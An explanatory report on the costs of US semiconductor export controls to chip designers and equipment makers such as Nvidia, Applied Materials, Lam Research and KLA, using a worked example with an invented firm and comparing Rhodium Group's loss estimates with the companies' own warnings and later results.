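# What semiconductor export controls cost chip firms: how the losses were forecast, what happened, and who pays

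## What the controls restrict and how they can cost a firm money

Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. The Netherlands and Japan, home to other important machine suppliers, tightened their own rules in 2023. The United States wants to slow China's progress in advanced computing and keep its own lead. But the controls also limit what American firms can sell to one of their largest customers, and firms, analysts and officials have been trying to estimate the loss in dollars since the controls began. Their estimates differ considerably, partly because they disagree about what would have happened without the rules and partly because they use the same name for different measures.

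An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Companies such as Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design the chips and pay a contract manufacturer, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to produce them. In the factories, known as fabs, machines lay thin films of material on a silicon wafer, print circuit patterns on it with light, etch away the surplus and inspect the result. The main makers of these machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only supplier of the printing machines that the most advanced chips require.

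China buys many chips because it assembles much of the world's electronics, and many of those chips leave the country again inside phones and computers. It made 31.4 per cent of the world's chip purchases in 2022, and American firms supplied 53.4 per cent of what it bought, according to *Collateral Damage*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. American sales to China were therefore about a sixth of the world market. Equipment makers relied on China even more. *Summary of Tech Controls*, an analysis of the October 2022 rules by the research firm Rhodium Group, put the Chinese revenue of four American equipment makers at $16.2 billion out of $53.2 billion, or 31 per cent. Customs data show only $6.8 billion of American equipment exports to China in 2021, because they miss what the firms sell through third countries.

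The rules have come in stages. Most of the dates below come from CSIS and from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

- May 2019: the US Commerce Department adds Huawei, the Chinese telecoms giant, to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that firms may supply with controlled goods only under licence.
- October 2022: the department requires licences for selling China the strongest AI chips and the machines for making advanced ones.
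- October 2023: it redraws the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to pass just beneath them.
- December 2024: it adds more kinds of machine, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and 140 more names on the Entity List.
- April 2025: it tells Nvidia that the H20, a chip the firm had built for China to fit the 2023 rules, now needs a licence.
- August 2025 and January 2026: it licenses the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, then agrees to consider licences for the stronger H200.
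- November 2026: it requires a licence for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. The controls extend to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence. Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse and few firms apply, while case-by-case review gives them a chance of approval. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the bureau expected that change alone to bring a hundred more applications a year.

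Firms adapt to thresholds, which affects any estimate of their losses. The 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the firm offered China the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600). The 2023 revision covered those too, and Nvidia designed the H20. Each time, sales of a weaker product replaced some of the lost sales until the next rule. Chinese buyers also adapted. Exporters have needed a licence to supply the foreign units of Chinese firms since 17 November 2023, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms, but a Chinese firm could still rent time on somebody else's chips in a third country. BIS (2026) presented the November 2026 rule as a way to close that route.

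### How a rule turns into a cost

The simplest cost comes from a blocked order, when a new rule stops a firm from shipping goods that a Chinese customer has already ordered. The firm loses little if it can sell the goods to another customer. Rhodium Group noted that most equipment suppliers had more than twelve months of orders waiting when the 2022 rules arrived, which made resale plausible for them. But CSIS, drawing on a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported in 2024 that the affected firms were not forming relationships with new buyers.

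The firm may also be left with stock that no one else wants. This risk is greatest for products made only for China. The H20 is an H100 with fewer cores, so an American buyer who can get the H100 has little reason to choose it. Chip designers also commit to orders with their manufacturers months ahead, so they can still owe money for chips after losing the customer.

A licence does not guarantee the order either, because China can block the imports. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July 2026, six months after the H200 became eligible, a Commerce official told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and stopped shipping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were held in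 Hong Kong that month because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

Firms also lose some business that the controls do not restrict. The New York Fed study found American firms drawing back from Chinese companies that the controls did not target, apparently for fear that they would be next. The study shows that relationships failed to form but cannot show why, so the motive is a guess. CSIS suspects that buyers in other countries have also begun to prefer suppliers less exposed to Washington's decisions. Fear of a rule can also raise sales for a while. According to the Congressional Research Service, the slow drafting of rules, and temporary licences after they take effect, may give Chinese firms time to stockpile. A firm's sales may therefore be unusually high in the last year before a rule and unusually low in the first year after it.

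Export controls can also cost a firm money by pushing its customers to Chinese suppliers. Huawei used to rely on Qualcomm, an American designer, for its advanced phone chips. After it was cut off from them, it developed its own with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. CSIS wrote in 2024 that Qualcomm might lose more than $10 billion of revenue that year as a result. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips already dominated the market when the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. Such losses can continue after a control is lifted, since the rival spends its new revenue on a better product. It is harder to determine how much of the loss the controls caused, because Beijing adopted a plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, five years before the Huawei listing, and some of the substitution would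 have happened anyway.

The industry's defenders worry most about research spending. Designing chips and machines costs a great deal before the first sale, and firms pay for it out of current revenue. CSIS describes a worst case, a "death spiral", in which lower sales lead to less research, worse products and still lower sales. The evidence available at the time did not show one. The New York Fed study found that affected firms' revenue and profitability had dropped, but their capital spending (on plant and equipment) had held steady.

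Compliance work is probably the least well measured cost. An exporter that wants to send H200s to China must certify, with data, that American customers will not wait longer as a result and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American users. It must also describe how the buyer screens its own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. BIS estimated that the applications would add 28.3 hours of work a year for the whole industry, but that covers only filling in forms, not the laboratory's fees or the customer checks. The November 2026 rule extends compliance work to data-centre operators. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises them to assess whether their linked sites together count towards the threshold for serving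 Chinese customers, which is 12 million units of processing performance. About 570 chips would reach it if each had the maximum performance BIS set for H200-type licences. Operators already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Violations can be expensive. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to unlawful sales to a Chinese military university, and the Justice Department put its penalties at more than $140 million.

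### An invented firm

Marlow, an imaginary chip designer, sold $10 billion of chips last year, which was its revenue. The chips cost $4 billion to make, leaving $6 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 60 per cent. (Nvidia reported 74.8 per cent for the quarter to October 2026.) After spending $2 billion on research and $1 billion on everything else, Marlow had a pre-tax profit of $3 billion.

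Chinese customers paid $2 billion of Marlow's $10 billion in revenue. That 20 per cent is Marlow's exposure, the most it could lose in China at current sales. Anyone can calculate this exposure from accounts that report sales by country.

Now BIS requires a licence for Marlow's best chip and refuses to grant one. Over the next year Marlow sells $0.9 billion of older chips in China and finds buyers elsewhere for $0.5 billion of the output it had planned to send there. Estimating what the rule cost Marlow requires a counterfactual, meaning what sales would have been without the controls, and no one can observe that. Suppose Chinese orders would have grown by a fifth, to $2.4 billion, and sales elsewhere would have stayed the same.

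| $ billion | Year before the rule | Next year without the rule (counterfactual) | Next year with the rule (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in China | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Sales elsewhere | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Revenue | 10.0 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Cost of making the chips | 4.0 | 4.16 | 3.76 |
| Charge for stranded stock | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 60% | 56.8% |
| Research and other expenses | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
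| Profit before tax | 3.0 | 3.24 | 2.34 |

Lost sales are counterfactual sales minus actual sales. In China that is 2.4 minus 0.9, or $1.5 billion. For the whole firm it is 10.4 minus 9.4, or $1.0 billion, because resale elsewhere made up $0.5 billion. Marlow's annual report would show revenue falling by only $0.6 billion, because the other $0.4 billion of the loss was growth that didn't happen. If the rest of Marlow's business had doubled, the report would show no fall, but lost sales would be the same. Nvidia's total revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, so its growth alone doesn't show how much the controls cost it.

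The estimate depends on the $2.4 billion being right. If Chinese orders would have fallen to $1.5 billion anyway, because local rivals were improving or Beijing was discouraging foreign chips, the loss in China is only $0.6 billion and the loss for the whole firm $0.1 billion. Estimates of real losses also depend on what sales would have been without the restriction. China banned some sales of memory chips by Micron, an American firm, in May 2023, and CSIS says this "likely contributed" to a 49 per cent fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. But the year ended that August, so most of it had passed before the ban, which can account for only a small part of the fall.

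Marlow's revenue is 10 per cent below the counterfactual, but its profit is 28 per cent below, partly because research and office costs do not shrink when a customer goes away. Marlow also had to take a $0.3 billion charge for chips it had made for China and could not sell elsewhere. A charge is an accounting loss on stock and purchase commitments that a firm can no longer use. If managers respond by holding research at a fifth of revenue, the lost sales will also reduce research, with spending about $0.2 billion lower than without the rule.

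### Why one event yields several honest figures

Marlow could truthfully say the rule cost it $0.3 billion, the amount of the charge. Accounting rules require the firm to record this charge promptly, so it is often the first number in the news. It is also the most certain number, because it is based on existing goods and signed contracts. It measures waste and excludes the profit Marlow would have made on later orders.

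An investor would rather know about the next quarter. Marlow's lost sales in China come to about $0.4 billion a quarter, and they may first appear as a cut in guidance, the company's published forecast of its own next results. A forecast of $2.6 billion for the quarter might become $2.2 billion. Such a cut is strong evidence because it comes from managers who can see the order book, but there is no cut to see once a company leaves China out of its forecasts from the start. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Nvidia projected about $130 billion for the quarter after October 2026. Its interim chief executive said the forecast included no licensed chips of the H200's family for China, and outsiders can't tell from the forecast how much she would otherwise have included.

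A policy analyst usually wants a full-year figure, which is $1.5 billion if the question is about the Chinese market, or $1.0 billion after resale if it is about the firm. Either figure can mislead readers who aren't told which one it is.

The largest figure is for sales in a market that Marlow never entered. Suppose its managers expected Chinese demand for AI chips to reach $20 billion a year by the end of the decade and thought they could win a quarter of it. They can say that the controls cost them $5 billion a year in sales, which is two and a half times their exposure. Accounts can't confirm or refute this figure, because Marlow never made those sales. It could still be the most important figure if the managers were right about the demand and their share.

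These figures can't be added together. The year's lost sales already include the quarter's and what customers would have paid for the stranded chips, so adding the $0.3 billion charge would count those chips twice. Marlow's lost profit is the $0.6 billion of margin it missed on its lost sales plus the $0.3 billion it spent on chips that nobody bought.

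## Estimating first-year lost sales from a company's sales in China

The simplest forecast of what a control will cost a firm starts from its exposure, the revenue it earns in the restricted market. The forecaster multiplies exposure by the share of it that the rule blocks, then subtracts whatever blocked output the firm can sell to other customers within the year:

lost sales = (exposure × blocked share) − resale elsewhere

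Marlow, the invented chip designer, had an exposure of $2.0 billion and sold only $0.9 billion in China after the rule. A forecaster with perfect foresight would have set the blocked share at 55 per cent, or $1.1 billion, and subtracted $0.5 billion for resale to get $0.6 billion. That matches the fall in Marlow's reported revenue, but its lost sales were $1.0 billion once forgone growth is included. The formula leaves out that growth because it assumes that next year would have looked like last year. A forecaster who expects growth has to include it in the exposure figure first. With an exposure of $2.4 billion, a blocked share of 62.5 per cent and the same $0.5 billion of resale, the estimate is $1.0 billion.

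The arithmetic takes minutes, so analysts can publish an estimate within weeks of a new rule. Their estimates differ almost entirely because they use different inputs, starting with their assumptions about how exposed the company's sales are.

### Which sales count as Chinese

A company can attribute sales to China based on where it sent the invoice, where it shipped the goods, or where the buyer has its headquarters. The resulting totals can differ by billions of dollars.

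Estimates of Chinese chip demand depend on whether they count all chips shipped to China or only those bought by Chinese companies. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* put Chinese demand in 2018 at $109 billion, or 23 per cent of world chip sales. Its authors, Varas and Varadarajan, were consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) working for the American chip industry's trade association. They counted only what Chinese device makers bought, reasoning that the company designing a device chooses its chips, wherever the device is assembled. Other reports often gave about $160 billion, which would be 34 per cent, because they included chips that foreign brands such as Apple ship to Chinese factories for their own devices.

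American firms' exposure depends heavily on this choice. Varas and Varadarajan estimated that American firms supplied about 45 per cent of the narrower market, and that these sales came to $49 billion, or 22 per cent of the firms' revenue. If they had the same share of the wider market, their exposure would be $72 billion, or 32 per cent of revenue. The narrower figure suits a ban on selling to Chinese companies, because Apple could keep buying. The wider figure suits a ban on all chip shipments into China, though the loss would shrink as Apple moved its assembly to other countries.

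Invoices can mislead even more. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of $17.1 billion from China and $23.7 billion from Singapore, based on customers' billing addresses. It said that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing and that shipments there made up less than 2 per cent of its revenue. Some observers suspected that the rest of the chips billed to Singapore were going to China. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports that Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, put physical deliveries to the country at under 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Neither figure shows where the other chips went.

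Singapore's share had reached 22 per cent by the quarter to July 2025, according to a filing that Wccftech quotes. In the following quarter Nvidia began classifying revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and *Segment Information*, a note in its next annual report, recalculated earlier years on the new basis. This raised reported Chinese revenue for the year to January 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, with no change in the number of chips sold. Revenue attributed to Singapore and other smaller markets fell by $27.2 billion, of which $16.2 billion moved to the United States, $7.9 billion to China and $3.0 billion to Taiwan. These are net changes that don't trace individual sales, but they suggest that most of the reassigned revenue came from American customers and a substantial minority from Chinese ones.

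Counting sales by customers' headquarters can also mislead, because Nvidia applies this method only to direct customers, many of which are Taiwanese firms that build servers for other companies. Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24 per cent could be as much as $10 billion, and some of it may have come from Chinese end customers.

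The right measure depends on what the rule forbids:

| Measure | What counts as Chinese | Nvidia's China revenue, year to January 2025 | Rules it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Sales invoiced to China | $17.1 billion (13%) | None, since the controls follow the goods and the buyer |
| Shipping address | Goods delivered to China | Not published | Bans on exports to a place, such as the October 2022 chip rules |
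| Buyer's headquarters | Sales to Chinese companies, wherever they take delivery | $25.0 billion (19%) | Entity List bans and the October 2023 extension to Chinese firms' foreign units |

Classifying sales by invoice address, delivery address or customer headquarters does not work for the November 2026 rule on data centres. If a Malaysian operator buys chips and rents them to a Chinese company, all three are in Malaysia. A forecaster would need to know who rents the machines, and chip designers' accounts do not show that.

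### Which year to start from

A company's exposure to China also changes from year to year, partly because of earlier controls. Customers with Chinese headquarters accounted for 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2024, 19 per cent the next year, 9 per cent the year after that and under 6 per cent in the quarter to April 2026. A forecaster who starts from the latest figure will correctly find that a new rule would take little more revenue from Nvidia, but will underestimate the losses from the controls as a whole.

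The choice of share makes a large difference. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Chinese customers would account for about $22 billion of that at their share from two years earlier, but only about $6.5 billion at their April 2026 share. The larger figure generously assumes that Chinese demand would have grown as fast as the American boom in AI spending, but the smaller one treats sales already reduced by past controls as normal. A forecaster who relied on Nvidia's August 2026 guidance, which left out Chinese sales of data-centre computing chips, would arrive at zero.

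An export rule usually blocks only part of a company's sales in China. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers was $9.66 billion in the quarter to April 2025. Of this, $4.6 billion, or 48 per cent, came from shipping data-centre chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20. A year later Nvidia shipped no such chips to China and had not yet earned anything from its H200 licences, but its revenue from Chinese customers was still $4.55 billion. These customers were presumably buying products below the thresholds, such as chips for gaming PCs. With a blocked share of 48 per cent and no growth, the formula would have predicted remaining revenue of $5.1 billion.

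Nvidia's lost sales are unusually easy to estimate because the blocked sales all came from one family of chips, and the company reported what it had earned from them. Equipment makers sell machines that work equally well for permitted and forbidden chips, so forecasters have to use other information to estimate what share of their sales is blocked.

### Rhodium Group's estimate from company revenue

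Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place* (2022) estimates the loss to four American equipment makers from the October 2022 rules, with enough detail for readers to reproduce the calculations. The first calculation is top-down, starting with the companies' total revenue in China and narrowing it to the part the rules affect.

The four companies do not publish how much of their $16.2 billion of Chinese revenue came from fabs making advanced chips. Rhodium therefore estimated the split from each type of fab's share of China's chipmaking capacity, assuming that fabs with 10 per cent of the capacity buy 10 per cent of the machines.

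It also needed a dividing line between affected and unaffected fabs. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The rules covered processors and other logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, but Rhodium drew its line at 22, the last generation to use flat transistors. To make newer generations, a chipmaker has to switch to transistors with a raised fin, and the controls cover the machines for making those. Counting every fab at 22 nanometres assumes that all their owners would want to upgrade. The line is also a poor fit for memory, which by Rhodium's figures made up 90 per cent of China's leading-edge capacity. The rules define advanced flash memory by its number of layers, not by nanometres.

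Chinese-owned fabs at or below 22 nanometres had 8.8 per cent of the country's capacity. Adding the fabs that foreign companies run in China, chiefly the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, raises the share to 32 per cent. Rhodium multiplied each company's Chinese revenue by both:

| $ million | Revenue in China | Loss if the rules hit Chinese-owned fabs only | Loss if they hit foreign-owned fabs too |
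|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 7,535 | 666 | 2,409 |
| Lam Research | 5,412 | 478 | 1,730 |
| KLA | 2,660 | 235 | 850 |
| Teradyne | 632 | 56 | 202 |
| Total | 16,239 | 1,435 | 5,191 |

Rhodium's table applies the same estimate of the blocked share to all four companies in each scenario. For Applied Materials, 666 divided by 7,535 is 8.8 per cent, and 2,409 divided by 7,535 is 32 per cent. The other three rows give the same two percentages. The estimates therefore account for how much each company sells in China but not for what it sells there or to whom, even though Teradyne makes machines for testing finished chips and Lam makes etching machines.

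The $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion forecasts cover two different policies. BIS had given Samsung, SK Hynix and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC one-year licences for their Chinese fabs. The lower figure was the forecast for the rules as they stood, and the higher one was the forecast if Washington let the licences lapse. Reporting the two as a range would make a political decision look like statistical uncertainty.

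### The same loss estimated from factory spending

Rhodium's second calculation is bottom-up, estimating what the affected fabs were likely to spend on machines and how much of that would have gone to American suppliers. The spending figures came from SEMI, the trade association for the firms that supply chipmakers. Chinese-owned fabs at or below 22 nanometres would spend $4.6 billion in 2023, and all fabs at that level in China, including foreign-owned ones, would spend $7.8 billion.

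Rhodium then multiplied each spending figure by the American companies' market share and estimated losses of $2.8 billion and $4.7 billion. It did not publish the share, but dividing each loss by its spending figure gives about 60 per cent in both cases.

The two calculations use the same formula with different inputs, which is clear once the bottom-up one is split into exposure and blocked share. SEMI expected all fabs in China to spend $15.4 billion in 2023, and 60 per cent of that is $9.2 billion.

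| | Top-down | Bottom-up, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| American exposure in China | $16.2 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Blocked share, Chinese-owned fabs only | 8.8% | 30% |
| Lost sales, Chinese-owned fabs only | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Blocked share, all advanced fabs | 32% | 51% |
| Lost sales, all advanced fabs | $5.2 billion | $4.7 billion |

Rhodium Group attributed the disagreement to the difference between capacity, meaning the machines a fab already has, and spending on new machines. Chinese-owned advanced fabs were expanding, and machines for advanced chips cost more, so in 2022 these fabs accounted for 24 per cent of spending with less than 9 per cent of capacity. Foreign-owned advanced fabs had about 23 per cent of capacity but, by the same data, only 12 per cent of spending. The bottom-up figure is therefore higher when the rules apply only to Chinese fabs and lower when they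 apply to all fabs.

This explanation is right about the first pair of estimates but incomplete for the second. In 2023 the advanced fabs together were due to account for 51 per cent of spending but 32 per cent of capacity, so the bottom-up loss should have been higher than the top-down one. It was lower because the market was shrinking. Total spending on machines in China was $24.3 billion in 2021, and SEMI's data had it falling by more than a third by 2023. The top-down method applied its percentages to revenue from before the fall, and the bottom-up method applied its own to spending after it. With the same $16.2 billion of exposure, the bottom-up percentages would have produced losses of $4.9 billion and $8.3 billion. The two high estimates therefore do not confirm each other. They are close because the top-down method multiplied a larger exposure by a smaller blocked share, and the two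 products happened to be nearly equal.

The choice of year matters even more in the bottom-up method. Advanced fabs, both Chinese-owned and foreign-owned, spent $14.8 billion in 2021 and about half as much in 2022, as foreign companies cut back. Assuming a 60 per cent American share, the 2021 spending implies a loss of $8.9 billion, nearly twice Rhodium's figure for 2023. The narrow estimate, which counts only Chinese-owned fabs, varies less because their spending was about the same in all three years.

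Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place* puts the loss under the existing rules at $1.4 billion to $3 billion a year, or 9 to 19 per cent of the companies' sales in China. The 19 per cent matches the bottom-up estimate of $3.1 billion for 2022, not the $2.8 billion for 2023. The rules were in force for less than three months of 2022, so that figure estimates what the companies would have lost if the rules had applied all year.

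### What Rhodium assumed

Rhodium itself listed the main weaknesses of its top-down method. It assumed that American firms would have kept their share of the Chinese market without the controls, which overstates the loss if Japanese, Dutch or Chinese rivals would have won some of those orders anyway. It also assumed that spending follows capacity, which its own bottom-up figures contradict. It could not exclude revenue unrelated to chipmaking machines, such as that from Applied Materials' small substrate business, so its estimate of exposure is slightly too high. And it assumed that suppliers would resell none of the blocked machines to other customers, despite their long order backlogs.

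Most of these assumptions raise the estimate, but several omissions lower it. The same machine can often serve a 14-nanometre or a 22-nanometre process, and Rhodium expected nervous suppliers to refuse some sales that the rules allowed, but it didn't count those losses. It also left out the makers of chemicals and other materials, whose sales depend on new fabs opening. China was the second-largest market for those materials, worth $11.9 billion in 2021. The estimate also excluded the effects of higher memory prices on phone and computer makers.

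It is impossible to say in advance whether the errors cancel. A bottom-up forecast carries another risk, because a prediction of factory spending can serve as the counterfactual only if it ignores the new rule. If SEMI's 2023 figure already allowed for Chinese fabs being unable to buy, the forecast would leave out part of the loss.

### Choices to state, and signs that one was wrong

Anyone publishing such a forecast should state at least these choices. Each can be wrong in a different way, and the company's later accounts often give a clue to which one was.

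| Choice | Sign that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Which sales count as Chinese | Revenue moves between countries when the company changes its definition, with no change in what it sells |
| The base year | The firm loses more than its whole exposure, which should be the ceiling |
| Which licences the government will grant | Sales to a group of customers, such as foreign-owned fabs, continue when the forecast had them stopping, or the reverse |
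| The blocked share | Some companies lose far more than forecast and others less, though the forecast treated them alike |
| Demand and market share without the controls | Sales of machines or chips that the rules do not cover also miss the forecast |
| Resale elsewhere | Sales in China fall as forecast, but total revenue does not |

In Rhodium's case, the first sign of a problem was in the share of sales it assumed would be blocked. BusinessLIVE (2022) reported that Applied Materials expected to lose $250 million to $550 million of sales in the quarter ending 30 October 2022, and a similar amount in the next three months. Over four quarters, that would be $1.0 billion to $2.2 billion, which is within Rhodium's range of $0.7 billion to $2.4 billion for the company. But the low end of Rhodium's range was for a policy that licensed foreign-owned fabs, and those fabs did get licences, so $0.7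 billion is the fairer comparison. Even the low end of Applied Materials' forecast, at $1.0 billion over four quarters, is higher than that.

Rhodium's estimate for Lam Research was further off. Caixin's *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam's Revenue* (2022) reports that the company expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023, whereas Rhodium estimated $0.5 billion under the existing rules and $1.7 billion if they tightened. Lam expected to lose 37 to 46 per cent of its revenue from China, compared with 32 per cent in Rhodium's worst case.

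Lam's figure was also a forecast, and managers have some reason to give investors pessimistic forecasts, since a smaller loss later will look like good news. But a general tendency to pessimism would not explain why Applied Materials expected to lose 13 to 29 per cent of its Chinese revenue and Lam at least 37 per cent. Lam would lose more if it sold a larger share of its machines to Chinese memory makers, the customers that Rhodium expected the rules to hit hardest. A single percentage for the whole industry misses this difference. A forecaster with each company's sales by type of customer could set separate blocked shares for memory and logic, which would give a different estimate for each firm.

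## How the equipment makers' forecasts turned out

Within six weeks of the October 2022 rules, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had each told investors how much it expected to lose. The companies knew which Chinese customers had ordered which machines, something Rhodium Group could only approximate.

| Firm | Sales in China, latest annual report | Firm's warning | Period | Warning as share of Chinese sales | Rhodium's estimate, one year |
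|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $7.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion, or $1.5–2.0 billion after licences and other relief | Year to October 2023 | 33%, or 20–27% | $0.7–2.4 billion |
| Lam Research | $5.4 billion | $2.0–2.5 billion | Calendar 2023 | 37–46% | $0.5–1.7 billion |
| KLA | $2.7 billion | $0.6–0.9 billion before resale | Calendar 2023 | 23–34% | $0.2–0.9 billion |

The three companies' warnings measured slightly different things. In Insider Monkey's *Applied Materials, Inc. (NASDAQ:AMAT) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022), Applied's finance chief, Brice Hill, estimated a loss of up to $2.5 billion before any mitigation and hoped to recover $0.5 billion to $1 billion of that, partly through licences. KLA's figure did not account for reselling blocked machines, but its finance chief, Bren Higgins, said in AllMind AI's *KLAC Q1 2023 Earnings Call* that other customers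 were already waiting for some of them and that KLA expected to redirect them during 2023. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, gave a single range in MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* and did not say how much resale it allowed for.

Before any relief, the three equipment makers' warnings total $5.1 billion to $5.9 billion, about four times Rhodium's top-down estimate of $1.4 billion for the same firms under the rules as they stood.

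Lam's large figure seems to come from its memory customers. Memory makers bought 52 per cent of the machines Lam sold in the quarter to September 2022, and makers of flash memory alone bought 39 per cent. In the following quarter, memory was only 23 per cent of KLA's sales of inspection systems, according to KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2023). Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, described his company as weighted towards processors. These shares include customers worldwide, so they are only a rough guide to who was buying in China. But the rules covered flash memory with 128 or more layers, and YMTC, a large Chinese memory maker, was already selling 128-layer chips.

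Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, also forecast that gross margin would fall from 46 per cent to 44.5 per cent in one quarter, mainly because the Chinese orders Lam had lost were more profitable than the rest. A forecast of lost sales alone would therefore understate the lost profit.

Applied's warning was the first that could be checked against results. The company had expected to lose about $400 million in the quarter to October 2022 and the same again in the next quarter. The October quarter's loss was $280 million, but Hill then raised the forecast for the next quarter to $490 million. That brought the total for the two quarters to $770 million, against about $800 million in the original warning. Some of the loss may have moved from the October quarter into the next.

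Applied's total revenue reached a record $6.75 billion, because delayed parts arrived in the last weeks of the quarter and let the company complete more than $200 million of extra deliveries. An analyst on the call said there didn't seem to have been much of an impact at all. But China made up only 20 per cent of revenue, according to TelecomLead's *Applied Materials expects $2.5 bn hit from China export curb*. That is about $1.35 billion, well below the average of $1.9 billion a quarter in the annual figures Rhodium used. The rules account for only about half of that gap.

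### Lam's sales in China after the warning

Lam is the easiest firm to follow because OpenCapital's *China — Revenue* lists its revenue from China for every quarter from mid-2021 to March 2026. The table adds up these figures by calendar year. The last column gives China's share of Lam's sales for a single quarter, since that share varies a good deal within a year.

| $ billion | January–June | July–December | Year | China's share of Lam's sales |
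|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.73 | 2.79 | 5.52 | 30% (September quarter) |
| 2023 | 1.67 | 3.18 | 4.85 | 40% (December quarter) |
| 2024 | 3.12 | 2.90 | 6.02 | 31% (December quarter) |
| 2025 | 3.31 | 4.14 | 7.45 | 43% (September quarter) |
| 2026 | 3.75 | 2.89 (to September) | 6.64 (nine months) | 35% (September quarter) |

Lam's warning looked accurate for the first half of 2023, when its sales in China were 39 per cent lower than a year earlier. If the second half had matched the first, sales for the year would have been $3.3 billion. That would have been $2.2 billion less than in 2022, within the range Lam had forecast. But in the three months to September, sales doubled from the previous quarter to $1.69 billion, and sales for the whole year fell by $0.67 billion.

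The warning could still have been right, because it was a forecast of lost sales, which depend on what Lam would have sold without the controls. Lam lost $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023 only if its Chinese sales would otherwise have reached $6.9 billion to $7.4 billion, a quarter to a third above 2022. Archer would not have expected such growth in October 2022, when he thought world spending on equipment would fall by more than 20 per cent the next year. But Chinese customers bought far more than anyone had forecast. Some bought more because they feared further rules, and Lam would not have had those orders without the controls.

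Lam probably lost much of its business with the restricted memory makers, roughly as it had forecast, and won unexpected orders from other Chinese fabs. Its accounts show only the net effect. The first half of 2023 was also the bottom of a worldwide slump in memory spending, so the rules did not cause all of the early decline.

KLA's sales held up from the start. In the last quarter of 2022, the first full one under the rules, China accounted for 23 per cent of its $2.98 billion revenue, or about $690 million. That was slightly more than the quarterly average of the year before, although Higgins had estimated a gross loss of $100 million for the quarter. The damage showed mainly in servicing, where revenue fell 2 per cent from the previous quarter because KLA could no longer maintain machines for some Chinese customers. In April 2023, the company told investors it could resume some of the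 shipments it had left out of its forecasts. Export Compliance Daily's *KLA Said It Got 'Clarification' on US Chip Controls* (2023) reports that the government had clarified what the rules allowed, and that makers of older-generation chips, in China and elsewhere, were investing more than KLA had expected.

### Why Chinese spending rose instead of falling

Rhodium's bottom-up estimate relied on a market forecast that was far too low. It used SEMI data in which fabs in China would spend $15.4 billion on equipment in 2023, down from $21.6 billion in 2022. Suppliers sold about $7.5 billion of equipment there in the second quarter of 2023 alone. That figure is calculated from SEMI's total of $12.21 billion for the second quarter of 2024, reported by TelecomLead, and the 62 per cent increase over the year before given in Asia Economy's *SEMI "Q2 Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Up 4% YoY...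 China Share 46%*. Four quarters at $7.5 billion would make $30 billion, about twice the forecast. Sales in China were about $49.5 billion in 2024 and, according to SEMI (2026), $49.3 billion in 2025.

The two series may differ in coverage, since SEMI's sales figures include machines for testing and packaging chips, which a count of fab spending could leave out. But those machines are too small a part of the market to explain a doubling.

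The Chinese boom came while other customers were cutting back. World equipment sales were $26.8 billion in the second quarter of 2024, only 4 per cent more than a year earlier. Sales outside China fell by about a fifth over the same period, from $18.2 billion to $14.6 billion. The suppliers had expected customers elsewhere to buy the machines they could not sell to China, but for a while Chinese customers made up for weak demand in other countries.

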